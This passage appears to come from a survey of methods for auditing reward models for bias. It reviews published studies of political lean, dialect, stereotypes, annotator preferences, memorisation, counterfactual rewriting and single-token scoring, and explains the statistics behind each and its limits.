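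Two statements matched by topic can still differ in accuracy, specificity and writing quality. On climate change, for example, one side's statement may be more accurate, in which case a higher score for it is not a bias. To investigate the role of truth, Fulay and colleagues trained their own reward models on four datasets of true and false statements, after removing political content. These models still scored left-leaning statements higher in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset. The lean in the public models therefore need not come from annotators' political opinions. To check whether writing style was responsible, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple model that uses only short sequences of words. It reproduced the lean for one of the four datasets, the one generated by language models, but showed no clear relationship to the results for the other three, and they leave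 the cause open.

### African American Language

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and sound patterns. They took 1,843 RewardBench items and used published rules to translate the prompt and both responses from White Mainstream English (WME) into AAL. Accuracy fell for every model, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. All 17 models preferred the WME version of a response to its AAL translation, with effect sizes (d) from 0.44 to 1.03. The models also preferred WME responses when the prompt was in AAL.

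Mire and colleagues repeated the comparison of the two varieties on 2,365 pairs written by people and got a very different result. Six models significantly preferred WME, nine significantly preferred AAL, and two had no significant preference. The effect for SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct-v1.0 went from 0.47 in favour of WME to 0.65 in favour of AAL.

Neither set of pairs isolates the effect of dialect. Linguistics students who speak AAL rated translations made with one of the two rulesets 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.01 for sounding natural, so a reward model could be penalising awkward text rather than dialect. The human-written pairs avoid this problem, but they come mostly from social media and have no prompts, so the models had to score them as replies to an empty message.

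The direction of translation may also affect the results. The WME text is the original in the RewardBench set, but in most of the human-written set the original is a tweet in AAL and the WME version is the translation. A general preference for original text would push the results towards WME in the first set and towards AAL in the second, which is how they differ. Such a preference is less likely to explain the loss of accuracy on translated items, because both responses in each pair are translations. That loss could still reflect unnatural wording, and measuring it assumes that the better response stays better after translation.

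### Stereotypes and gender

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, converted existing tests of social behaviour into preference pairs. They evaluated 27 models, 16 of them dedicated reward models and the rest mostly DPO policies, and analysed five in depth. They made 2,123 of the pairs from StereoSet, which gives a short context and several ways to continue it. Each of these pairs has one continuation that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it.

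For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the log-odds they report correspond to these shares:

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Share in which the anti-stereotypical continuation scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The overall figure looks neutral only because preferences in opposite directions cancel out. With 78 pairs, the figure for religion cannot be distinguished from 50%. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 have a significant preference for gender stereotypes, and none has the opposite preference.

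The two continuations in a StereoSet pair can still differ in how plausible or familiar they are. Winogender, another of the converted datasets, gives tighter control because the versions of each sentence, which mentions a person in some occupation, differ only in the gendered expression. On 240 pairs of male and female versions, six of the 16 dedicated reward models favoured the male version, four favoured the female version, and six showed no significant preference. ArmoRM was almost exactly neutral on Winogender but had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet among the five models studied in depth. A model can be indifferent between "he" and "she" on average and still favour sentences that fit a stereotype, so an auditor who used only Winogender would have missed ArmoRM's preference for stereotypes.

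Changing even one word can require changing another. In 34 of the 240 pairs that compare a gendered pronoun with "they", the verb also changes from "was" to "were". When the gendered pronoun was female, the models scored these pairs differently from the rest.

The wording of the prompt is harder to control, because StereoSet and Winogender were not written as requests to a chatbot, so the tester has to invent the request. InternLM2-7B at first scored the anti-stereotypical continuation higher in 59% of StereoSet pairs, but this fell to 45% when Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to continue the text. The effect was much larger on questions of everyday morality. INF-ORM-70B chose the acceptable action in 39.4% of properly matched pairs under the original prompt and in 99.6% once the prompt stated the task, so the low first score came from the format of the test rather than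 a moral failing in the model.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) also reports that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes and that they match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly.

### What annotators rewarded

An auditor can also form hypotheses by examining the data reward models learn from. Asking annotators what they value is not enough. Participants in PRISM said how much seven attributes mattered to them, but Chen and colleagues found that features the survey didn't cover, such as length, formatting and refusal language, were at least as strongly associated with their ratings.

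In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) find such features without naming them in advance. They convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one embedding from the other within each pair. They then use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites such a list as a combination of a few features, to represent each difference with about four of 32 features. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a description such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and they keep the description only if the resulting labels correlate with the feature's strength.

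This first stage shows how the responses in a dataset differ. To find which differences annotators rewarded, they fit a logistic regression for each feature:

P(first response wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the strength of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ turns the sum in brackets into a probability, as the Bradley–Terry formula does with a difference in scores. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning when length is held constant. The formula adjusts for length but not for the other 31 features, so those can still confound the result.

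Across seven datasets, the features captured about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. They also showed that annotators in different datasets reward opposite things. In votes from LMArena, a public website where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered that chance by 14 points. Developers often mix the two datasets, which means they train on conflicting judgments about refusals.

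### What reward models memorise

These descriptions concern the data, and a reward model may learn something else from it. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied this by training the same reward model on 25 different subsets of a dataset. Each pair was in the training data for 20 of these runs and absent from the other five. The counterfactual memorisation of a pair is

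mean P(chosen beats rejected) when the pair was in training − mean P(chosen beats rejected) when it was not

Suppose annotators preferred a one-word answer to a long one. Models trained on this pair might give the short answer a 0.85 probability of being preferred, and models that never saw the pair only 0.30. Memorisation is the difference, 0.55, so the models get this pair right mainly because they have seen it. For another pair, in which the longer answer won, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.90. Memorisation would then be 0.05, because the models could predict the preference from what they learned on other pairs.

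Verhoeven and colleagues applied this to 57,900 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from Community Alignment, using a one-billion-parameter base model. They found that the reward models predicted unseen pairs well when the chosen response was longer or more complex, but had to memorise many of the pairs where it was shorter or simpler. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs often had very brief chosen responses, sometimes a single word. Similarly, the models predicted unseen pairs well when the chosen response complied with the request, but had to memorise many of the pairs where it refused.

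The models also learned details of how researchers had built the datasets. In PRISM, they favoured the styles of particular language models and did badly on unseen pairs in which the participant had preferred a response from a usually unpopular model. In Community Alignment, they did much worse on unseen pairs from less educated participants, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

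Verhoeven and colleagues also argue that reward models memorise the wrong pairs, because memorisation was highest where people had a strong preference, and those pairs should be easy. In PRISM, this is partly because the training loss included the size of each person's preference, but they found a similar pattern in Community Alignment, where the loss did not include it. The scores for individual pairs are noisy because performance on each unseen pair was estimated from only five runs. The links to length and other features are correlations.

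A reward model can learn to rank pairs correctly in its own training set when the shorter response was preferred, while still favouring length everywhere else. An auditor who tests it on pairs from that set will underestimate the bias, so the test pairs should come from data the model has not seen.

### From a pattern in the data to a claim about the model

A pattern in preference data suggests what a reward model may have learned, but the model's preference can be stronger, weaker or different. In WebGPT, annotators chose the longer response only 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. In RLCD, balancing the training pairs by length only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62. An auditor who looked only at the data would have expected the WebGPT reward model to have a mild preference for length and the balanced RLCD model to have none.

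Movva and colleagues tested one pattern by changing the data and retraining. A reward model they trained on the LMArena votes chose the right response on only 8.9% of the safety prompts in RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the feature for refusals was strongest. A model trained on the altered data scored 46.2% on safety, with no significant loss elsewhere. This shows that those votes had made the reward model less safe, which the regression alone could not establish.

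Without such an experiment, the same data can support several accounts of what a model learned. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to penalise irrelevant material or to penalise mentions of sustainability, and either would fit the training data about equally well. To tell which it learned, an auditor has to use the model to score responses to prompts in which the user asks about sustainability.

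## Rewriting responses so that one attribute changes

When an auditor can't use existing responses to distinguish between two accounts of what a reward model has learned, they can create new responses to compare. The auditor asks a language model to add or remove one attribute of a response and leave everything else alone, then scores both versions with the reward model. The two versions form a counterfactual pair. If they really differ in only one attribute, that attribute must have caused any difference between their scores.

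### The average effect of an attribute

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) define this effect precisely. For a prompt X, let Y(1) be a response that has the attribute and Y(0) the same response without it. The effect of the attribute on a reward model r is then

ATE = average of [r(X, Y(1)) − r(X, Y(0))]

ATE stands for average treatment effect, a term that statisticians also use in drug trials. The attribute takes the place of the drug.

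A dataset contains each response either with the attribute or without it, just as a patient in a trial either took the drug or did not. Comparing existing responses that have the attribute with others that lack it gives what Reber and colleagues call the naive estimate, which can be confounded.

They also define two narrower averages, one for how much reward responses with the attribute would lose without it, and one for how much reward responses without the attribute would gain from having it. These can differ a great deal. An auditor who wants to know what a policy could gain by starting to flatter users needs the average over responses that don't yet flatter them.

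### Off-target changes

Reber and colleagues use GPT-4o as the rewriter. To vary length, they tell it to make an answer longer or shorter and change nothing else, but it often makes other changes too, called off-target changes. For example, GPT-4o lengthened a short, casual answer about video games, written mostly in lower case, but also gave it standard capitals and punctuation. The reward model ArmoRM scored the original 0.117 and the longer version 0.155. When GPT-4o shortened the longer version again, the score fell only to 0.147, so most of the gain probably came from the tidier writing.

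RATE's remedy is to rewrite twice and compare the two rewrites, leaving out the original. Suppose a flattering response scores 5.0. The score falls to 3.2 when the rewriter removes the flattery, then rises to 4.1 when the rewriter restores it. If the rewriter had changed only the flattery, the score would have returned to 5.0. The 0.9 shortfall comes from off-target changes, such as dropping a vivid example.

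Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 5.0 − 3.2 = 1.8, which wrongly includes the effect of losing the example. Comparing the two rewrites gives 4.1 − 3.2 = 0.9, which excludes it because both rewrites lack the example.

To see when this works, we can split the score into two parts. The first part comes from the flattery and the features the rewriter never touches, and it equals a₁ with the flattery and a₀ without it. The second part comes from features the rewriter may disturb, and it equals v in the original response, e after the first rewrite and e′ after the second.

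Original: a₁ + v

Flattery removed: a₀ + e

Flattery restored: a₁ + e′

The true effect is a₁ − a₀. One rewrite gives (a₁ − a₀) + (v − e), and the double rewrite gives (a₁ − a₀) + (e′ − e). In the example, v − e is 0.9 and e′ equals e. For a single response, e and e′ may differ by chance, but the difference averages out over many responses as long as the off-target changes follow the same distribution whether the rewriter adds or removes the attribute.

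The algebra also assumes that the disturbed features add the same amount to the score whether or not the response has the attribute. Under these two assumptions, Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average and becomes more precise as the number of responses grows. They don't claim that real rewriters always satisfy these assumptions.

The error does not cancel if the off-target change depends on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose the rewriter adds a useful suggestion, worth 0.4 points, whenever it adds flattery, and deletes the suggestion whenever it removes flattery. The suggestion then raises the score of every flattering version by 0.4 points relative to its partner. The double rewrite still gives an estimate of 0.9, but the flattery itself is worth only 0.5.

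Errors can also build up with each rewrite. If the rewriter loses a little detail every time, the response it has rewritten twice will score too low. This makes the attribute's effect look too small for responses that began with the attribute, and too large for those that began without it. The two errors partly cancel in a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of response.

The second assumption fails if, for example, a list raises the reward only in text without typing errors. The double rewrite would then measure the effect of a list in GPT-4o's tidy prose, which may be larger than the effect in the original responses.

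### Testing the double rewrite

Reber and colleagues first tested the method on a question with a known answer. They added typing errors to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel. The true effect of an initial vowel on a reward model's score should be close to zero.

One review that began with a vowel and had errors in 30% of its words scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the errors without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite, which began with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate compares the original with the first rewrite, and implies that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points. The double-rewrite estimate compares the two rewrites, and implies no effect. Across the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the errors became more common,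 while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

In a second test, they used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, because length should hardly affect whether it rates a review as positive. They made eleven versions of a dataset of about 9,000 reviews and raised the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% in the first version to 100% in the last. The naive estimate of the effect of length changed greatly from one version to the next. The single-rewrite estimate stayed fairly close to zero but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate barely moved.

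A third test measured how much helpfulness affected ArmoRM's scores as complex responses became more likely to be helpful. The true effect was unknown, but it should have stayed the same. Both rewriting methods gave nearly constant estimates, but the naive estimate grew.

Showing that an estimate stays constant across versions of the dataset is weaker evidence than showing that it is correct, because it could be wrong by the same amount in every version. This would happen if the rewriter always added a useful suggestion along with the attribute. The first two tests are therefore more convincing, but they cover only two simple attributes, the first letter and length.

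Reber and colleagues then applied the method to several leading public reward models. The naive estimates were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the length bias other researchers report may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, whose developers tried to correct length bias and other faults, improved less on length than the naive estimate implied and may have started to penalise complexity.

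The randomly chosen examples in the paper's appendix include eight answers rewritten for length. The average effect is 0.019 on ArmoRM's scale with a single rewrite and 0.002 with the double rewrite. The correction removes most of the apparent effect here, though eight answers are too few for a firm estimate.

Estimates could also be smaller because the rewriter was told only to make answers longer or shorter, not by how much. The two versions of an answer may therefore differ in length much less than the long and short answers in the original data, which would reduce the measured effect even without any confounding. An auditor can check this by reporting the change in length along with the change in score.

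### Which changes reverse a preference

Whether an effect of 0.9 changes which response wins depends on how far apart the two responses originally scored. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) study such reversals in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*. They start with a prompt and two responses. They rewrite the response the reward model prefers to make it worse in one respect, or the other response to make it better, and check whether the preference reverses.

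If the preference reverses, they call the rewrite a counterfactual, a narrower use of the word than in "counterfactual pair". If it doesn't, they call the rewrite a semifactual. In one of their examples, a user asks for advice about a school exam. Making the preferred answer vague lowers its score but leaves it ahead of the other answer, so this rewrite is a semifactual. Rewriting the preferred answer to encourage cheating puts it behind, so this rewrite is a counterfactual.

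Whether a rewrite reverses the preference depends on the scores of both responses. Suppose the preferred answer scores 2.0, the other scores 1.0, and a vague rewrite of the preferred answer scores 1.4. The rewrite still scores higher than the other answer, so it is a semifactual. If the other answer had scored 1.6, the same drop of 0.6 would have reversed the preference. A semifactual is therefore not evidence that the reward model ignores vagueness.

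Jiang and colleagues use 15 attributes. Four concern the response's manner: appropriateness, assertiveness, engagement and neutrality. Four concern how easy it is to follow: clarity, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The other seven concern its content: correctness, helpfulness, informativeness, relevance, harmlessness, sensitivity (whether it involves private information) and whether it avoids answering. To compile the list, they asked GPT-4o why one response might have scored higher than another, grouped its answers and compared them with the attributes in existing datasets.

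GPT-4o first picks out the words in a response that relate to an attribute. It then rewrites the response, with an instruction to keep its changes near those words. Without that instruction, the rewrites differed more from the originals in both wording and meaning.

They define the preference flip rate of an attribute as the share of comparisons in which its rewrite reverses the preference. They calculated it for three small reward models. Two of these share an architecture, but only one of the two was trained on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. On preferred responses from that dataset, this model was the most sensitive of the three to rewrites that made the response more harmful, and its ranking of the 15 attributes had little in common with the other models' rankings. The method therefore detected a difference that one would expect from the training data.

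Two models can also agree on a comparison for different reasons. When a user asked about the owner of a phone number, both models with the shared architecture preferred a response that withheld the information. One reversed its preference after any of several rewrites, including one that only made the response less polite. The other reversed it only when the rewrite revealed private or informative details. The second model's preference seems to have depended more on privacy, which the original scores alone could not have shown.

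These flip rates don't isolate the effect of an attribute as well as the double rewrite does. Jiang and colleagues showed GPT-4o the scores of both responses and told it to make the rewritten one better or worse than the other overall, as well as in the named attribute. A rewrite labelled "clarity" may therefore also have made the response better or worse in other ways.

A narrower follow-up test is easier to interpret. GPT-4o had often made polite questions rude by inserting "the hell", as in "What the hell do you mean?". Jiang and colleagues collected 110 such pairs and counted how often five reward models scored the rude version higher:

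| Reward model | Share preferring the rude version |
|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 75% |
| DeBERTa-large, version 2 | 56% |
| DeBERTa-large, version 1 | 51% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 30% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 15% |

With 110 pairs, the two DeBERTa results are consistent with the phrase having no systematic effect on the score. Only the Pythia model clearly tended to score the rude version higher, and the two larger models usually scored the polite one higher.

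### Comparing reward models with people

A causal effect does not show whether a preference is a bias, since people may share it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore add human judgements to the double rewrite. They study five attributes:

- length, meaning extra words without extra substance
- structure, such as numbered lists
- jargon, meaning technical terms the answer does not need
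- sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user
- vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones

Each attribute had 100 queries. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from users of Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. Those for sycophancy contained an opinion that a response could flatter, and those for vagueness were about language research. GPT-4o answered each query, rewrote the answer to strengthen the attribute, and then rewrote that version to weaken the attribute again. The two rewrites formed the test pair.

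None of the original responses had the attribute that GPT-4o added, so in every pair, the version without it was the one GPT-4o had rewritten twice. If each rewrite loses some detail, this makes the reward models' preference for all five attributes look stronger than it is.

Bharadwaj and colleagues calculate skew and miscalibration. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the version with more of the attribute higher. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model's choice differs from the majority of three human judges. Miscalibration can be high even when the reward model and the judges favour the attribute equally often. If each chooses the flattering version in 50 of 100 pairs, they could agree on every pair or on none.

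They tested four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset from Skywork. On average, the models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs, but the rate varied widely across the five attributes.

Structure had the highest skew, at 89.5%, but people chose the structured version about as often. Miscalibration was only 12.6%, so this strong preference is not a bias on these queries. However, the appendix prints the prompt for removing sycophancy where the prompt for removing structure should be. This may be only a printing error, but if GPT-4o received that prompt, the plainer versions may have kept their structure.

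The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in only 33.7%. This is compatible with the small effect of length that Reber and colleagues found, because even a slight preference for longer answers is a bias when people usually prefer shorter ones.

For jargon, the skew was 47.5% for the reward models and 20.9% for people. People disliked jargon, while the reward models had little overall preference either way. Miscalibration was above 50%, and random choices with the same skew as the reward models' would have disagreed with people's on about 49% of pairs. The reward models' choices on these pairs therefore gave no useful indication of what people preferred.

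Miscalibration for vagueness was also above 50%, with a skew of about 61%. The reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, but their choices differed from people's on 40.6% of pairs. Three general language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

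The human verdicts are noisy, especially on length and sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues count a unanimous vote as full agreement and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Average agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. Three people choosing between two responses by tossing coins would average 75% on this measure, although the option to vote for a tie could lower that figure. Some of the miscalibration on these attributes therefore probably reflects inconsistent human votes. Agreement on vagueness was higher, at 85.7%, but the judges were three of the paper's authors, who knew what the study was testing.

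#### The link to training data

To find where the preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response was structured, it was labelled as preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the test pairs, the correlation between having more of an attribute and being chosen averaged +0.36 when a reward model chose and −0.12 when people did. They conclude that training can turn slight patterns in the data into strong preferences.

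The figures for structure fit this account, since a lean of 65.5% in the data became a skew of 89.5%. The figures for jargon fit it less well, because the labels slightly favoured jargon and the reward models were close to indifferent. The people in the new study stand out for how much they disliked it. They were not the people who labelled the training data, and they judged different responses, so the reward models may have learned the tastes in their training data without exaggerating them.

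#### The proposed fix

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the biases with more training. For each attribute, they took training pairs in which neither response had it, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They then trained the reward model to score the original chosen response above the new version. They used only 500 to 1,000 new pairs per attribute, and added 250 ordinary pairs for structure and jargon. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

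| Attribute | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench barely changed. Miscalibration fell clearly only for jargon and vagueness. The intervals treat the results before and after training as separate samples, although they come from the same pairs, so a paired analysis would probably be more precise.

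The reward models had not favoured structure or sycophancy more than people did. Training them against these attributes moved their skew away from people's, and the estimates of miscalibration rose slightly. A developer should therefore compare a reward model's preference with human judgements before trying to remove it.

The improvement on jargon and vagueness may also be partly specific to the test. GPT-4o used the same rewriting instructions to make the new training pairs and the test pairs, so the reward models could have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of adding jargon. Responses in which people had used too much jargon would be a better test.

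### Attributes that do not change alone

In a perfect counterfactual pair, only one attribute differs. This is possible for a random username in a prompt, but not for length. The extra words in a longer answer either add information, which changes the content, or make the answer repetitive or padded, which is also a reason to score it differently.

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) tried to change the length of responses without changing their content. They had GPT-4o-mini add or remove filler, repeat or cut redundant sentences, and paraphrase. A classifier checked that the meaning was the same, and rejected fewer than 1% of the results. They compared these variants with the other response in each original pair, and counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of the comparisons reversed the reward model's preference. By this measure, 47.43%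 of 49,861 pairs were biased.

The figure comes from pairs selected so that the preferred response was longer, so it does not describe preference data in general. The paper also acknowledges that the method assumes content and length can be cleanly separated. Removing a repeated point may preserve an explanation's meaning but make it harder to follow. A reward model that reverses its preference after such an edit may be responding to the change in clarity.

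Kim and colleagues note that length and content normally vary together, and that their edits produce responses unlike natural ones. The edits isolate length better, but the test then measures the reward model's behaviour on unusual text. A policy may learn to write longer answers by adding detail, and the effect of padding on reward would then be a poor guide to how much reward the policy gains.

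Confidence is hard to isolate. "This drug may cause drowsiness" and "This drug causes drowsiness" differ in confidence, but they also make different claims, and one could be accurate when the other isn't. If a reward model scores the second higher, the cause could be its tone or its content.

The double rewrite can't solve this problem, because the second rewrite restores the original meaning along with the attribute. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o rewrote a response to make its sentiment negative. The response listed what a criminal justice degree can provide, and the rewrite said that the degree can't provide it. ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the sentiment positive again. The double rewrite gives a large effect of 0.070, but the negative version was also factually wrong, so the drop may have had little to do with sentiment.

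The attribute may not be defined for some responses. When GPT-4o had to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, the second rewrite was a question about whether the user wanted them "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues look for such cases by reading samples, and try to use only datasets where the attribute makes sense for every response.

In all these cases, the estimate still measures the average change in score when a particular rewriter follows a particular instruction on a particular set of responses. Reber and colleagues point out that changing the instruction changes the attribute being measured. "Make this longer" and "make this longer by repeating points already made" can have different effects on the same reward model's scores, and neither is the effect of length itself. An auditor should publish the instruction with the estimate and repeat the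 test with other rewriting models.

The auditor can also split a mixed attribute, such as length, into versions that people can judge. One set of rewrites could add only repetition and another only relevant detail. If repetition raises the score but people see no improvement, the reward model has a length bias. If only the added detail raises the score, the reward model may be rewarding better answers.

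## Changing the prompt and comparing every one-word answer

An auditor can also leave the responses alone and change the prompt. This could show whether a reward model trained on the Community Alignment data penalises every mention of sustainability or only irrelevant ones. Suppose the auditor writes two answers about kettles, one of which mentions energy use, and scores both under two prompts. The numbers are invented:

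| Prompt | Mentions energy use | Does not mention it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which kettle should I buy? | 1.2 | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Which kettle is best for the environment? | −1.9 | −3.5 | 1.6 |

Each prompt has its own free constant, so it means nothing that the answer mentioning energy use scores 3.1 points lower under the second prompt, where it is more relevant.

The gap between the two answers doesn't depend on the constant. It goes from −0.8 to 1.6 when the prompt changes, so this model penalises energy use only where it is irrelevant. If the gap had stayed at −0.8, the model would be penalising the topic itself. The constant doesn't affect rankings either, since adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves their order unchanged.

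### Scoring the whole vocabulary

With only two answers, the result may depend on which two the auditor wrote. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided this choice by scoring every possible answer, which is feasible if each answer is a single token. Tokens are the units in which language models process text, usually words or parts of words. A reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and one built on Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000. These vocabularies include word fragments, emoji, pieces of code and words in many languages.

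Exhaustive token search starts with a question that a single word can answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The auditor scores every token as the whole response, then sorts the scores. Because the search covers every token, it identifies the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers with certainty.

Christian and colleagues applied this method to ten public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3 models. Nine were in the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with two billion parameters. The models' average scores on this question ranged from −30.4 to 16.6, so only rankings can be compared across models.

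Most of the top answers were unsurprising. GRM-Gemma2-2B gave its highest scores to "LOVE", "felicity" and "love". It also ranked "sonder" highly, a word a writer invented in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. GRM-Llama3.2-3B, from the same developer, put "freedom" first, one of many differences that seem to come partly from the base models.

The lowest-scoring tokens were more surprising. For GRM-Gemma2-2B they were mostly violent words and slurs, and for GRM-Llama3.2-3B they were mostly code fragments. But the second-lowest token for GRM-Llama3.2-3B was "homosexuals", which scored −11.31, just above a code fragment at −11.43.

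### High scores and low scores

All ten distributions had a positive skew, with most tokens scoring low and a few scoring much higher. Christian and colleagues think this may be appropriate, since training a policy depends mainly on distinctions among high-scoring responses. The skew is also unsurprising, because most tokens in a vocabulary make no sense as an answer to this question.

Restricting the comparison to ordinary words makes it more informative. Christian and colleagues used AFINN-111, a list in which experts rated the emotional tone of words from −5 to 5, and fitted separate lines relating score to tone for positive and negative words. In eight of the ten models, the score rose more steeply with tone among positive words than among negative ones. In these models, scores therefore differed more between mildly and very pleasant words than between mildly and very unpleasant ones.

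To test whether this depended on the question, they also asked for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever. The result for "best" was similar, with nine of ten models showing the effect. For "worst", negative words scored higher, as they should, and on average the slope was steeper among negative words. But only five of the ten models showed this reversal, so the finding is weaker than the one for positive questions.

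Christian and colleagues compare this to framing effects in people, who pay more attention to an option's good features when choosing what to take and to its bad features when choosing what to reject. A simpler explanation is that a reward model distinguishes more finely among suitable answers than among unsuitable ones, which would be sensible. They also suggest that asking annotators which response is better, and never which is worse, may leave reward models less sensitive to harmful text. The experiment changed only the question put to the model, so it doesn't test this suggestion.

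### Answers that score badly on both questions

Christian and colleagues tested whether "best" and "worst" are simple opposites for a reward model by adding each token's scores on the two questions. If they were opposites, a token that scored high on one would score low on the other. The constants don't affect the ranking, because they add the same amount to every token's total. Non-committal answers such as "Depends" and "Impossible" ranked near the top because they scored well on both questions.

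Code fragments, insults and the names of groups of people ranked near the bottom. The lowest twenty tokens for GRM-Gemma2-2B included "Jews", "Africans", "Asians" and "gays". Christian and colleagues attribute this to harmlessness training, in which the names of minority groups may appear mostly in rejected responses.

These names also scored low as answers for the worst thing ever, where a model that treated the groups as bad would score them high. The model seems to penalise any mention of the groups in such an answer. The same twenty tokens include "whites" and "Germans", so for this model the list alone doesn't show that minorities fare worse than majorities. An auditor could test whether they do by comparing the names of different groups directly, under several prompts.

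These results can't show a bias without a reference judgement to compare them with. Christian and colleagues used rankings from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. They used the reward models to score the site's more than 7,000 items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?". The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between people and models was 0.29, so they agreed on the order of about 65% of pairs. Agreement was weaker among the 100 items people ranked lowest (0.08) than among the 100 they ranked highest (0.19).

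Some of the disagreements were very large. "Black people" was about 202nd in the human ranking but had an average rank of 6,591 across the models. "Human sexual activity" was 45th for people and 5,913th for the models. The site's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a vaguer question ("Which do you rank higher?"). Moderate disagreement would therefore mean little, but gaps of thousands of places are harder to dismiss.

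### Common words

Christian and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour words that are common in English. They first related each token's score to its frequency, then repeated the analysis while holding emotional tone constant, because positive words tend to be more common. The table shows how many of the ten models gave significantly higher scores to more common words.

| Question | Without adjustment | Adjusted for emotional tone |
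|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

They conclude that reward models overvalue common words, and suggest that this preference comes from the base model, which gives common words a higher probability because it learned to predict text. The evidence is good only for the negative question, because most of the apparent effect for "best" disappeared after the adjustment.

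Even if a reward model does score common words higher, that could be justified. "War" is more common than "perfidy", and most people would probably find it a better answer to what the worst thing is. Only human ratings of the same answers could show whether the higher scores reflect a bias.

### Word lists from psychology

It is easy to pick out striking examples from a ranking of 128,000 tokens. In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) therefore used word lists that psychologists had compiled for other purposes. The Big Two dictionary covers agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships with others, such as "love" and "friendship"). The second Moral Foundations Dictionary covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. Psychologists had validated such lists by checking,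 for example, whether conclusions drawn from people's word use agree with experiments or with how those people describe themselves.

The lists make a vague claim about values testable. If a reward model values relationships above individual achievement, communion words should rank above agency words as answers to what the best thing is, and below them as answers to what the worst thing is. To test this, the auditor compares the median ranks of the two lists under each prompt.

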